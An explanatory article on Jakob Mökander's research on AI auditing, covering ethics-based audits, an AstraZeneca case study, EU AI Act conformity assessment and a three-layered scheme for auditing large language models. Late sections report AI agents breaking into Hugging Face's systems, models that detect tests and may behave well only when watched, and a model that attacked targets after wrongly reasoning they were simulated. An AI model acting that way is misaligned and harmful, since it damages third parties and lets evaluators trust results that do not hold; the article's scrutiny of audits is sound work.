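# Jakob Mökander on auditing large language models and AI assurance

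## Mökander's career and what he means by auditing

Jakob Mökander is a technology-policy researcher who studies how people other than the builders of an AI system might audit it, by examining the system or the company behind it and reporting what they find. The idea draws on older kinds of auditing. In his doctoral thesis, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander (2023) traces modern auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to issue audited accounts to their investors. Safety audits of factories, food producers and airlines developed alongside financial auditing. His central claim is that AI can be governed better if independent auditors examine developers, models and finished products in a coordinated way. He has written most of this work with others, especially the philosopher Luciano Floridi, his doctoral supervisor.

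Mökander was advising on trade and investment at the Swedish embassy in New Delhi when he applied to Oxford. He has also been a consultant in McKinsey & Company's risk practice. He began his doctorate at the Oxford Internet Institute in autumn 2020, on a studentship funded by the drug company AstraZeneca, and completed the thesis in 2023. He spent the summer of 2022 as a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI and his final year as a visiting scholar at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. An undated biography, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Jakob Mökander*, lists him as director of science and technology policy at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, the former British prime minister's policy organisation, and as a research fellow at Yale's Digital Ethics Center. He held the director's title on 25 March 2025, according to the transcript of the House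 of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Financing and Scaling UK science and technology* (2025). The Tony Blair Institute also credited him and four others with writing *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a report that the Asian Development Bank's *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change* page dates to 26 February 2026.

His best-known proposal concerns large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind ChatGPT. A developer trains an LLM on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, until it can produce a likely continuation of whatever a user types. The model learns general patterns of language, so it can serve many products. Another company can adapt it to translate, write code or help doctors with a diagnosis, using a small set of examples from its own field or just written instructions. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) point out in *Auditing large language models*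 that this creates a problem for auditors, because the risk depends on where people use the system, and the company that trains the model is often not the one that puts it to use.

### What counts as an audit

Mökander and colleagues define auditing as a systematic and independent process in which someone gathers evidence about an entity's actions or properties, judges that evidence, and reports the result to those concerned. The entity can be a person, a company, a piece of software or a combination of these. In the thesis, Mökander makes explicit that the auditor also needs a baseline, fixed in advance, to judge the evidence against.

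An audit is a search for evidence that a company behaves as it said it would in its code of conduct. A certificate is an official document in which a third party attests that something meets a given standard. An audit may provide the grounds for a certificate but need not lead to one, and a company department can carry it out purely for internal use. AI assurance is broader than any of these and covers every way of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system can be trusted. It includes a developer's own performance tests, even if nobody independent has looked at them. In practice people mix up these terms, and accounting firms such as PwC and KPMG sell much of what Mökander calls auditing as "assurance".

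Mökander gives three reasons why auditing is promising. First, regular and transparent procedures improve governance. If a company must record what data it used and who approved what, people can later find out why a system went wrong and who should answer for it. Second, it is better to act before harm occurs. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, cite an estimate that a software bug can cost up to fifteen times as much to fix in testing as at the design stage. Third, an independent auditor, outside the normal chain of command, has less opportunity to collude with the people being audited and, he argues, judges more objectively.

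The 2022 article names only procedure and early action. The thesis and the paper on language models, both from 2023, add independence. Independence is also hard to secure. The thesis cites the researcher Mona Sloane, who argued in 2021 that an audit is not independent enough when the technology provider (the organisation that develops the system and makes it available) commissions it.

### Kinds of audit

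People use the word "auditing" for quite different exercises, which Mökander classifies in several ways. The categories overlap, so one audit can be external, collaborative and continuous at once.

| Kinds of audit | What sets them apart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance and risk | A compliance audit compares a system or process with a fixed rule. A risk audit asks open questions about how it works and what could go wrong. | Checking that a hiring program has had the bias audit New York City requires within the past year; asking its developers whom it might wrongly reject. |
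| Internal and external | The company's own audit staff do the work, or an outside firm does. | A bank's audit department reviews its loan-scoring program; the bank hires an accounting firm for the job. |
| Adversarial and collaborative | An adversarial auditor works without the developer's help, to expose harm. A collaborative auditor works with the developer, to provide assurance. | Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face-analysis tools in 2018 and found them less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men; a developer opens its records to an auditor. |
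| Governance and technology | A governance audit examines the organisation. A technology audit examines the system. | Asking who must approve a model before release; measuring how often the model errs. |
| Functionality, code (or model) and impact | A functionality audit looks at the rationale for decisions, a code audit at the program itself, and an impact audit at the effects on people. | Asking why postcode counts towards a credit score; reading the source code; counting which groups the program turns down. |
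| Before and after deployment | The auditor tests the system before anyone relies on it, or examines how it performs in use. | Testing a scan-reading program before a hospital adopts it; checking its errors on real patients a year later. |
| One-off and continuous | The auditor examines the system once, or keeps monitoring it. | A single review lasting some weeks; automatic daily checks on a system's outputs. |

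Mökander wants auditors to combine these approaches because each can reveal something the others don't. An outsider who can only give a system inputs and observe its outputs may detect discrimination without learning its cause. Someone with access to the company can trace the fault to unbalanced training data or poor testing, but only while the company cooperates.

### Auditing against ethical principles

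The baseline for an audit can be a technical specification, a law or a set of ethical principles. Mökander's doctoral research concerns audits against ethical principles that go beyond what the law requires, which he calls ethics-based auditing. He developed the idea in a 2021 article with Jessica Morley, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Floridi, which became the third chapter of his thesis. He avoids the phrase "ethical auditing" because it might suggest that the auditor behaves ethically, whereas he is referring to the audit's baseline. Companies undergo these audits voluntarily, to protect their reputation, prepare for coming regulation or catch faults early.

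Mökander leaves the choice of principles to the company rather than the auditor. For example, a lender that wants to be fair may want to treat applicants with similar finances alike, or to approve equal shares of men and women, and often it cannot do both. In his view, the auditor should check that the lender has stated its choice openly, justified it in public and kept to it.

This makes the method portable across industries and countries, but it also lets a company choose the principles it is audited against. The thesis uses the term "ethics shopping" for the abuse, in which an organisation mixes principles from different sources to justify what it already does. Mökander replies that an audit obliges the company to publish its principles, which invites criticism. This constrains the company when outsiders read the results, but only weakly when they never see them.

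The chapter is based on a review of 122 articles and reports, and much of it covers the limits of such audits. A system that behaves well in the laboratory may behave differently in use. Companies can cheat, as Volkswagen did when it fitted cars with software that manipulated their exhaust gases during emissions tests. Auditors may lack computing power, or the data on race or sex that they would need to detect discrimination. The cost may burden small firms most. Mökander expects research to ease the technical difficulties and policymakers to address the institutional ones, but he thinks organisations will have to keep managing conflicts between values.

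### The AstraZeneca case

When Mökander began his doctorate, the case for ethics-based auditing was almost entirely theoretical. AstraZeneca gave him the chance to watch a company go through such an audit. The company, which has more than 76,000 employees, uses AI to search for drugs, read medical images and sort reports of side effects. In November 2020 it published principles for data and AI, including that its systems should be fair, explainable and secure. In the last quarter of 2021 it brought in an outside firm to assess how far AstraZeneca had adopted them.

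Mökander and Floridi followed the preparations and the audit itself for twelve months. They joined weekly meetings, held online because of the pandemic, read working documents and interviewed 18 people for one to two hours each. The auditors reviewed the company's overall arrangements and then looked more closely at selected projects, mostly by questioning staff and reading documents. They did not examine source code, data sets or model outputs, which surprised some of the people they questioned. One remarked, "I don't see what this has to do with AI." The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours. Mökander and Floridi do not give its financial cost, but they report that roughly four full-time staff coordinated the company's AI governance during 2020 and 2021.

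Most of the difficulties were the ordinary ones of running a large company. The first was deciding what the rules covered. Some managers objected that they did no AI, only statistics that the industry had used for years. AstraZeneca gave up on defining AI and listed examples instead. The rules excluded a t-test, which is a routine comparison of two averages, but covered an automated test that sorts patients into the arms of a clinical trial. This approach was practical, but it left the company without an inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business to pick the projects they would examine in depth. That is a serious weakness in an audit that draws its authority from independence, and Mökander and Floridi mention it almost in passing.

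Researchers also took risk to mean harm to patients, while the commercial side took it to mean money and contracts. The company needed over six months to agree on its principles and another year to spread them through the business. Even during the audit, some parts of the organisation had not heard of the document that turned the principles into rules. Bought-in systems were even harder to deal with. When asked about the training data for one of them, an employee said they had tried and failed to get it, and that the auditors would have to ask the supplier. Mökander and Floridi conclude that audits must cover purchasing too, since otherwise a company can move its riskier projects to outside partners.

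They also saw benefits. The approaching audit prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams and gave business areas a reason to set up their own procedures. The most useful sessions were those in which the auditors dropped fixed questions and argued with the company's experts over how to tell whether a particular model was fair.

Mökander and Floridi set out to describe the obstacles, not to measure whether the audit changed the behaviour of any AI system. They accept that an audit of processes alone cannot support claims about the effects a self-learning system will have over time. The study is decent evidence that a large company can carry out such an audit, and of where it is likely to run into difficulty, but it does not show whether any patient benefited. Mökander and Floridi expect other large firms with AI principles, such as Google, Microsoft and IBM, to meet similar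 problems. That is plausible for the management problems, although a drug company already has long-established routines for safety, quality and data that a younger software firm may lack.

AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate and gave him access to the company. He disclosed this, had the university administer the studentship, and told the staff he worked with that his research would be critical. The published findings are not especially flattering, which counts in his favour. Still, a funder that is also the object of study can shape what a researcher sees, and he and his co-authors concede that a company has an interest in keeping its trade secrets. The later *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) does little to resolve this concern, because it drew on two years of observation at the same firm and three of its five authors worked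 there.

By the end of his thesis, Mökander had settled on five conditions for a workable ethics-based audit. It should follow a structured and transparent procedure, have a clear scope and baseline, assess both the technology and the organisation, include continuous monitoring, and be carried out by independent third parties. The AstraZeneca audit, his main empirical evidence, met only some of these conditions. It had an outside auditor and a published baseline, but it tested no technology, its scope was in dispute, and it was a single exercise.

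### Audits as ritual

*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, is the classic statement of the suspicion that all auditing may be mostly for show. Power called financial auditing a "ritual of verification" and argued that although auditors do look for fraud, they mainly produce comfort. For AI, the worry is that a company could buy an audit, show it to customers and regulators, and release a harmful system with its reputation improved. Sloane has argued that toothless audits may allow this.

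Mökander accepts much of the charge. He concedes that no audit will find every risk, but argues that a regular and open procedure can still help parties with competing interests trust one another. He also credits safety audits with improving the health and safety of industrial workers, while granting that they too can decline into box-ticking and a false sense of security. His remedies mostly concern how audits are designed: continuous monitoring, auditors who probe instead of working through a list, and the loss of an auditor's licence when a system they passed later fails.

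The appeal to trust does not really answer Power's objection, which is about comfort that nobody has earned. The safety record is a better argument, because factories can count injuries. Ethics audits of AI mostly have no such count. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), based on interviews with 34 people in the field across seven countries, found that these audits follow the stages of a financial audit but tend to lack measures of success, reporting to outsiders and solid involvement of the people affected. AstraZeneca's audit fits part of that description, as its audience was the company's own decision-makers. Safety auditors also have recognised international standards and the backing of public bodies such as the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Mökander wrote in 2023 that AI auditing had no institutions of comparable rigour, though he saw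 the beginnings of them in the European Union's proposed AI Act.

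## His reading of conformity assessment in the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. In *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) argued that the proposal would create a Europe-wide system of AI auditing under other names. The text rarely mentions audits, and then mostly in its annexes. Mökander's co-authors were Maria Axente, who advised a British parliamentary group on AI, the legal scholar Federico Casolari, and Floridi, who had sat on the expert group whose ethics guidelines the Commission was building on.

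The proposal sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and leaves most systems alone. A "high-risk" group between these includes AI used in medical devices, recruitment and policing. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, data and documentation. The Act calls this check a conformity assessment. Once the system is in use, the provider must track how it behaves, which the Act calls post-market monitoring.

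Mökander and his co-authors translated these terms into the language of auditing. A company's assessment of its own system becomes an internal audit, an assessment by a notified body (an outside organisation that a national authority has approved) becomes an external one, and post-market monitoring becomes continuous auditing. They wanted the EU to say this openly and plan conformity assessment accordingly, so it could use what auditors had already learned.

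Describing conformity assessment as auditing depends on a loose definition of an audit. The 2021 paper defines an audit as any structured process for checking an entity's behaviour against principles, regulations or norms. Mökander's 2023 definition also requires independence. By that standard, much of what the Act demands is not auditing, because the provider assesses its own product.

### Three routes to the market

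The first route is for AI inside products that already need an outside safety check, such as certain medical devices and lifts. The assessor who checks the product also checks it against the AI Act, so the manufacturer doesn't need a second procedure. The second route is internal control, where the provider does the assessment itself. In the third route, a notified body examines the provider's technical documentation and its quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its AI. The notified body then audits those procedures periodically.

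A software company that wants to sell a program for ranking job applicants must set up a quality management system and write technical documentation, because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. The documentation must state the program's purpose, how the company built it and why it made the main design choices. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the relevant annex, gives the next steps. The company verifies that its quality management system complies, examines its documentation against the Act's requirements, and verifies its design and development process. It does these checks itself, and no outsider has to examine the program before an employer uses it. The company then signs a declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years, adds the CE mark that lets products circulate in the EU, and registers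 the program in a public database.

The company's duties continue after the sale. The program must log its operations automatically, but the employer runs it, so the company needs the employer's cooperation to learn how it treats real applicants. If the program discriminates unlawfully, the company must correct or withdraw it and report the breach to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it. Mökander and colleagues valued this monitoring because it covers a system's effects, while the earlier assessment mainly covers its rationale and code. That matters most for a program that keeps learning from new data. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the company planned and documented at the outset do not count as substantial.

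Article 99 of the adopted Act sets the fines. A company that neglects its duties as a provider of high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €35 million or 7% for banned uses, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information. For small firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures in each case.

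### A circular rule

Mökander and colleagues read the draft as letting the provider of a system like this one use internal control if the system fully complied with the Act, and requiring a notified body otherwise. But the assessment is supposed to establish whether the system complies, so a company could not know which procedure to follow until it had completed one. They asked for clearer criteria and for safeguards against companies assessing themselves when the law requires an outside assessment.

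The law as adopted in 2024 does not have this problem. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, only providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may have a choice of procedure. The choice depends on harmonised standards, which are detailed technical rules written by European standards bodies to specify what a law requires. A biometrics provider that has applied these standards in full may assess itself, but otherwise it must use a notified body. A company can tell whether it has followed a standard without first deciding whether its product is lawful. Providers of systems for the other listed uses, including recruitment, must use internal control. The Commission's 2021 draft already divided the cases in much the same way, so the circularity came partly from the paper's reading of the draft.

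### Companies that assess themselves

The Commission justified its reliance on internal control by arguing that AI was a very innovative sector where auditing expertise was only beginning to develop, and that providers were best placed to step in early, while still designing a system. Mökander and colleagues partly agreed, because outside auditors often lack access to a company's internal processes and so have little influence on design.

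They still considered the checks too weak. Most high-risk providers would assess themselves, and the public would not learn how they had done it. A company in a hurry to release a product might do the assessment carelessly if nobody checked it. They proposed either making providers publish their assessments, including the trade-offs in the design, or having independent third parties carry out ad hoc audits of providers' quality management systems. The adopted Act requires neither of our recruitment company. National authorities can demand its documents and investigate, but they do not do so routinely.

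### Data "free of errors"

The other major criticism was that some requirements were vague or unattainable. The draft required the data used to train and test a high-risk system to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. Few large data sets meet that standard. A recruitment program might learn from ten years of hiring records that contain misspelt job titles, missing dates and the decisions of prejudiced managers. It is unclear whether a prejudiced decision counts as an "error", or how many misspellings are too many. The paper warned that people treat rules they cannot put into practice as a box-ticking exercise.

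This criticism has held up better than any other in the paper. The adopted Act asks for data that are "sufficiently representative" and "to the best extent possible" free of errors. A company can meet that requirement, but it still gives an assessor no threshold. Harmonised standards were supposed to provide one, but they were late, and the delay became one of the EU's reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

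The paper named five more areas in need of guidance, and the adopted Act dealt with them unevenly.

| Area | Complaint in 2021 | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Material scope | The definition of AI took in ordinary statistics, while the high-risk list missed uses such as setting insurance premiums. | It has a narrower definition, and the list includes pricing for life and health insurance. |
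| Conceptual precision | It was unclear which "subliminal techniques" the ban covered. | The technique must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, and cause or be likely to cause significant harm. |
| Procedural guidance | The draft did not say how long providers must keep logs or how often notified bodies must audit. | Providers must keep logs for at least six months. The Act sets no frequency for the audits. |
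| Institutional mandate | The new European AI board had an unclear role and depended heavily on the Commission. | A member state's representative chairs the board, and the Commission has no vote. |
| Resolving tensions | Providers needed help with conflicts between values, such as accuracy and privacy. | Providers must document their trade-offs, but the Act does not rank the values. |

### capAI

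Mökander also helped write a procedure that companies could use for the assessment. *capAI* (Floridi, Holweg and colleagues, 2022), on which he was the fifth of six authors, set it out in March 2022, while the Act was still a proposal. The procedure covers an AI system's design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. At each stage, the company checks what could go wrong and whether it has the means to prevent or correct it. Where values conflict, the company has to state its choice explicitly.

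The procedure produces three documents. The internal review protocol is the working record and includes the technical documentation that the Act requires. The company keeps it confidential but may have to disclose it in a legal dispute. The summary datasheet describes the system's purpose, functions and performance for the EU's public database. The external scorecard, which the law does not require, describes the system's purpose, values, data and governance for customers and others. The authors recommend the procedure for low-risk systems too.

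*capAI* is better understood as a way for a company to organise its own assessment than as the "independent" assessment it promises, because the company can fill in the protocol itself and outsiders normally see only the two summaries. It does give a later auditor something to examine. It is based on the 2021 draft, so a company using the original version today would have to check it against the amended law.

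### What general-purpose models owe

The 2021 proposal regulated AI systems by their intended use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. Mökander discussed this gap in 2023. The adopted Act has a chapter on general-purpose models. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, give the companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The Act includes exemptions for some open-source models.

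Providers of the most capable models have further duties because the Act classes these models as a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations poses such a risk. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties are not a conformity assessment. The model needs no CE mark or notified body, and the provider's own staff may do the tests.

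The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Companies can sign it to show that they meet these duties. Signatories with systemic-risk models commit to having qualified independent evaluators test them, in addition to their own tests. A company may skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and failed to find a qualified evaluator, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This is closer to the external auditing Mökander wants than anything the Act requires for a recruitment program, but the Code is voluntary and covers tests of the model more than the conduct of the company.

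### Which duties apply in December 2026

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law dated 8 July 2026 and available in full on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The law's stated reasons for the delay are missing standards and guidance, and member states' slowness in setting up their national authorities. The trade publication ComplexDiscovery reported that summer that the Act's general starting date had not changed, nor had the start of full enforcement by the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body.

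| Duty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027. |
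| Marking AI-generated content | In force since 2 August 2026, and since 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

So the recruitment company does not yet have to carry out a conformity assessment. If it starts selling its program before 2 December 2027 and leaves the design essentially unchanged, it may never have to. The exception is if the program is intended for use by public authorities, in which case the company must comply by August 2030. The paper objected in 2021 that it was unclear what counted as a "significant change" to an older system. That threshold now determines whether many existing products need to be assessed at all.

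The amending law also removed the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan on providers. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

### The argument over outside audits

Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) argue for more outside scrutiny in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. They work for Germany's national accreditation body, which checks that assessors are competent, but write in their own names. They argue that a single inspection reveals little about a system that keeps learning or whose workings are opaque, so assessors need to examine both the system and the organisation behind it, and keep checking once the system is in use. Under internal control, the maker of a recruitment program assesses it once, and no outside body monitors it afterwards.

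Jacobs and colleagues were also worried about regulated products. Under the 2024 Act, some assessors could approve a product without examining the company's quality management system. The Commission's first version of the Omnibus added that examination but dropped the compulsory checks on the AI system's documentation. They wanted both to be mandatory, and the final law includes both. The final law also lets the AI Office appoint "independent external experts and auditors" when it supervises certain systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

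The main argument against compulsory outside audits is about capacity. If the law required a notified body's approval before enough competent bodies existed, products would have to wait or assessors would approve them without proper scrutiny. Independence is a problem for outside assessors too, because, as critics of the Act have pointed out, they have contracts with the companies they judge. Every added procedure also costs money, which matters to legislators who have just rewritten the Act to reduce its burdens.

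The capacity argument is a good reason to delay outside audits, but not to rule them out. Under the Act, the Commission can extend outside assessment to recruitment and the other listed uses without a new law, provided it considers how well internal control is working and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Before 2028 it will have little evidence about how well internal control is working, because no company has yet had to assess itself under these rules. The ad hoc audits that Mökander and colleagues suggested in 2021 would provide some evidence, and would need far fewer assessors than checking every system before sale.

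## The three-layered approach to auditing large language models

Most AI audits before 2023 examined systems built for one task. An auditor can test a program that reads X-rays by comparing its readings with those of doctors. No single test is enough for a large language model, because other companies adapt it to many tasks. In *Auditing large language models*, published in May 2023, Mökander and colleagues proposed separate audits of the developer, the model and the products built on it, with each auditor using the others' findings.

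Mökander and colleagues call the choice between auditing LLMs and auditing the finished products built on them a false one. Some people would audit only the products, since that is where harm reaches the public. But a company that makes a hiring tool can't change how the LLM's developer collected its training data, and the developer still has to guard against harm it could reasonably foresee.

Mökander and his colleagues first reviewed 126 documents on AI auditing, found through five databases and the documents' own references. They sorted the existing procedures by type and compared their capabilities with the problems LLMs pose. The gaps led them to seven claims, and they then looked for the smallest set of audits that would satisfy all seven. They refined the result using comments from more than 20 interviews with researchers, professional auditors, policymakers and developers at leading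 AI companies. They describe the design of such audits as "an art, not a science". Their method is sensible, but they did not try the procedure out on a real developer, so the case for it rests on argument.

### The seven claims

1. Checking compliance is not enough, because few standards for LLMs exist and one model serves many industries.
2. Auditors must come from outside, because competition gives companies reasons to ignore their own auditors.
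3. Developers must cooperate actively, because they have the expertise and control the access.
4. Auditors must examine both the organisation and the technology.
5. Technical audits need significant changes, because they grew up around systems with a single function.
6. Audits of the model itself have a key role, because developers know little about later uses and need to warn the companies that build on their models.
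7. Some auditing must continue after release, because new abilities and new uses keep appearing.

The sixth claim is the most distinctive. Engineers already had established methods for auditing organisations and finished software, so the paper's main addition is a structured, independent audit of the model, the layer between the two.

### What each layer examines

The governance audit covers the developer's organisation. The auditor reviews how the company manages quality and risk, maps who is responsible for what, and assembles a dated record of the model's purpose, training data, design choices and tests. The audit should also cover safeguards on risky projects that the developer would prefer not to discuss in public.

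The model audit examines the LLM after its initial training and before anyone adapts it for a product. The auditor doesn't yet know what those products will be. Mökander and colleagues therefore recommend testing properties that relate to a known social risk, carry over into later products and are measurable with existing tools. They give four examples:

- Performance is how well the model does on a wide range of tasks. GLUE, a standard test, combines results from several language tasks into one score. Models quickly caught up with ordinary people on tests of this kind, which left little to compare, so the auditor needs many tests and harder ones.
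- Robustness is how well the model copes with unusual or hostile input. A test called AdvGLUE measures how vulnerable it is to deliberate attacks. An auditor can also compare its results for different groups of people.
- Information security means how hard it is to extract the training data. Attackers can recover names and social security numbers that a model has memorised. Training methods that reduce memorisation usually make the model less accurate and slower to train.
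- Truthfulness is how well the model distinguishes facts from plausible falsehoods. TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions in 38 subject areas, including healthcare and politics, gives the model a percentage score.

TruthfulQA was a reasonable choice in 2023 but is now dated, because its questions have been public for years and new models may have been trained on them. Mökander and colleagues also warn that a model with a high score may still be unreliable in a specialised field.

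The application audit covers a product built on the LLM. The auditor first checks whether the product's purpose is lawful and ethical, and whether it fits the uses the LLM's developer intended. Regardless of that purpose, the auditor then studies the product's effects on people and the environment, before launch and continuously afterwards.

| Layer | Access the auditor needs | Who receives the results | Risks it is best placed to catch |
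|---|---|---|---|
| Governance audit | The most: staff, premises, internal documents and details of the training, under nondisclosure agreements | The developer's managers and directors get the full report. Regulators and companies that build on the model get selected evidence. | Malicious use; leaks of private information |
| Model audit | The model as its developer sees it, and the training data, but not the company's internal processes | The developer, which can redesign the model or restrict its uses, and companies that build on it | Leaks of private information; false or misleading answers |
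| Application audit | The least: use of the product, its public documentation and sometimes its input data | The public, at least in summary | Discrimination; users who trust a humanlike system too much |

Mökander and colleagues would require governance and model audits of every company that develops and distributes LLMs, and use application audits more selectively. They considered requiring governance audits of companies that build on LLMs too, but thought these companies were too numerous and scattered. They say that publishing audit results stops companies from covering up bad ones. But they expect most reports from governance audits, which go deepest, to stay private, so outsiders would see less of these audits than of the other two kinds.

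### Tracing bias in a hiring tool

To see how the layers should work together, suppose the recruitment company that had to assess its own program under the EU's rules builds a new version on another company's LLM.

The governance auditor visits the LLM's developer and finds that much of the training text comes from old web pages in which most of the engineers are men. The developer's terms allow the model to rank job applicants only if the customer tests for bias. The auditor passes on both facts. The model auditor then gives the LLM pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name, and finds that it describes the men as leaders more often. Whether this is unlawful discrimination depends on the country and the job, so the model auditor records it only as a known limitation.

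The application auditor reads that record, checks what the recruitment company has done about the problem and runs similar pairs of CVs through the finished program. Suppose the program passes, but after some months of use the logs show that it ranks women returning from career breaks low. None of the test CVs included a career break. The logs go to the recruitment company and to the LLM's developer. If other customers' products show the same pattern, the cause is probably in the model, and the developer should retrain it and update its documentation. If only this program does, the recruitment company may have introduced the bias by adapting the model to its past hiring records. At the next governance audit, the auditor checks whether the developer has a procedure for acting on such logs.

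An audit at any one layer would have missed part of this. But the method works only if findings from one layer reach the others, and a company has an obvious reason not to send the model's developer evidence that the company's own product discriminates. Mökander and colleagues suggest that developers could make access to their models conditional on application audits, though a developer that did so might lose customers to competitors with no such requirement.

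### Independence and cooperation

The second and third claims are in tension. Mökander and colleagues want auditors to be independent of the developer but also to work with it to reduce risks and help shape its future models. They accept that people may reasonably ask how independent such auditors are. They reply that nobody can evaluate an LLM properly without resources and knowledge that the developer is best placed to supply.

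That reply justifies access to the company but not help with design, because an auditor who advises on this year's safeguards will be judging their own advice next year.

An outside investigation in 2026 shows the benefits and drawbacks of cooperating with a developer. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let in two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. They obtained about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and reasoned,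 which they could not have collected without OpenAI's cooperation.

METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove any non-public information from the report except the basic terms of the engagement. METR stood by its conclusions, but admitted that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgment in drafting, editing and negotiating what to leave out. The admission is unusually candid, though one would expect an auditor who needs to be invited back to have this worry. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned remedies, which are matters for a governance audit.

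### Do the tests measure the right thing?

A test has construct validity if it measures what its designers mean it to measure. Mökander and colleagues concede that their model audits depend on this and that it is hard to achieve. People disagree about what counts as fair or toxic, and philosophers disagree about what truth is. Mökander and colleagues also cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. They argue that auditors can use imperfect definitions while researchers improve them, just as courts decide every day whether a statement is false without settling the philosophical debate about truth.

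This is a fair reply to the philosophical worry. Since then, the risk that a model may recognise a test has also become pressing. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a rerun of a test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models. Newer models behaved better than an older one, but also stated more often that they were in a test. Better training might explain the improvement, or the models might behave well because they detect that they are being tested. AISI and the models' developer, Anthropic, disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's news report *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

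Anthropic has tried to measure the effect in its own models. The pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) discusses the results for Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of the test records, Anthropic's reviewers found signs inside the model that it took the situation for a test and let this influence a real choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, an auditor can't tell how far to trust a good result.

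In a model audit, failed tests are easier to interpret than passed ones and provide stronger evidence. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's technical report on the same case, that an earlier Claude model, Mythos 5, often justified attacks by reasoning, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

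### Who should do the auditing

Mökander and colleagues leave open who should audit large language models and describe five possible arrangements. Developers could choose and pay private firms, as companies do for financial audits. A government agency could do the work, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. The other options are an industry body funded by members' fees, a non-profit funded by grants and donations, and an international organisation like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Private firms have a reason to keep up with the technology, but depend on the goodwill of the companies they audit. A government agency would be more independent and consistent, but might be slow, and other countries might not accept its judgments.

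They support the point about private firms with a 2013 study of pollution auditors in India by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues. Factories had previously chosen and paid their own auditors. In the experiment, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. The study suggests that who pays the auditor matters at least as much as what the auditor examines, and it is better evidence than most of what is cited in the AI debate.

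Leaving the question open is reasonable in a first proposal, but it weakens this one because the main argument is that the three audits work only in coordination, and nobody is made responsible for coordinating them. The conclusion does suggest that like-minded developers set up and fund an independent industry body to conduct or commission all three. That would solve the coordination problem, but the companies under audit would be paying for the body.

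### Are three layers enough?

Mökander and colleagues describe the audits as "jointly sufficient" to identify the risks of LLMs, and their appendix extends this to "the full range" of risks. Later in the paper, they concede that the audits miss some risks. For example, automation may put translators and copywriters out of work even if the model works perfectly. They argue that the right response to this is political and social reform, and that an audit can be worth doing without solving every problem.

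That defends auditing, but it doesn't justify the word "sufficient". The paper states that its approach does not capture all the known risks. It doesn't argue that the audits identify such risks but can't remove them, although an application auditor who studies effects on people could notice that translators are losing work. It would be easier to defend the narrower claim that, together, the audits cover most of the harm that a developer, or a company using the developer's model, could prevent.

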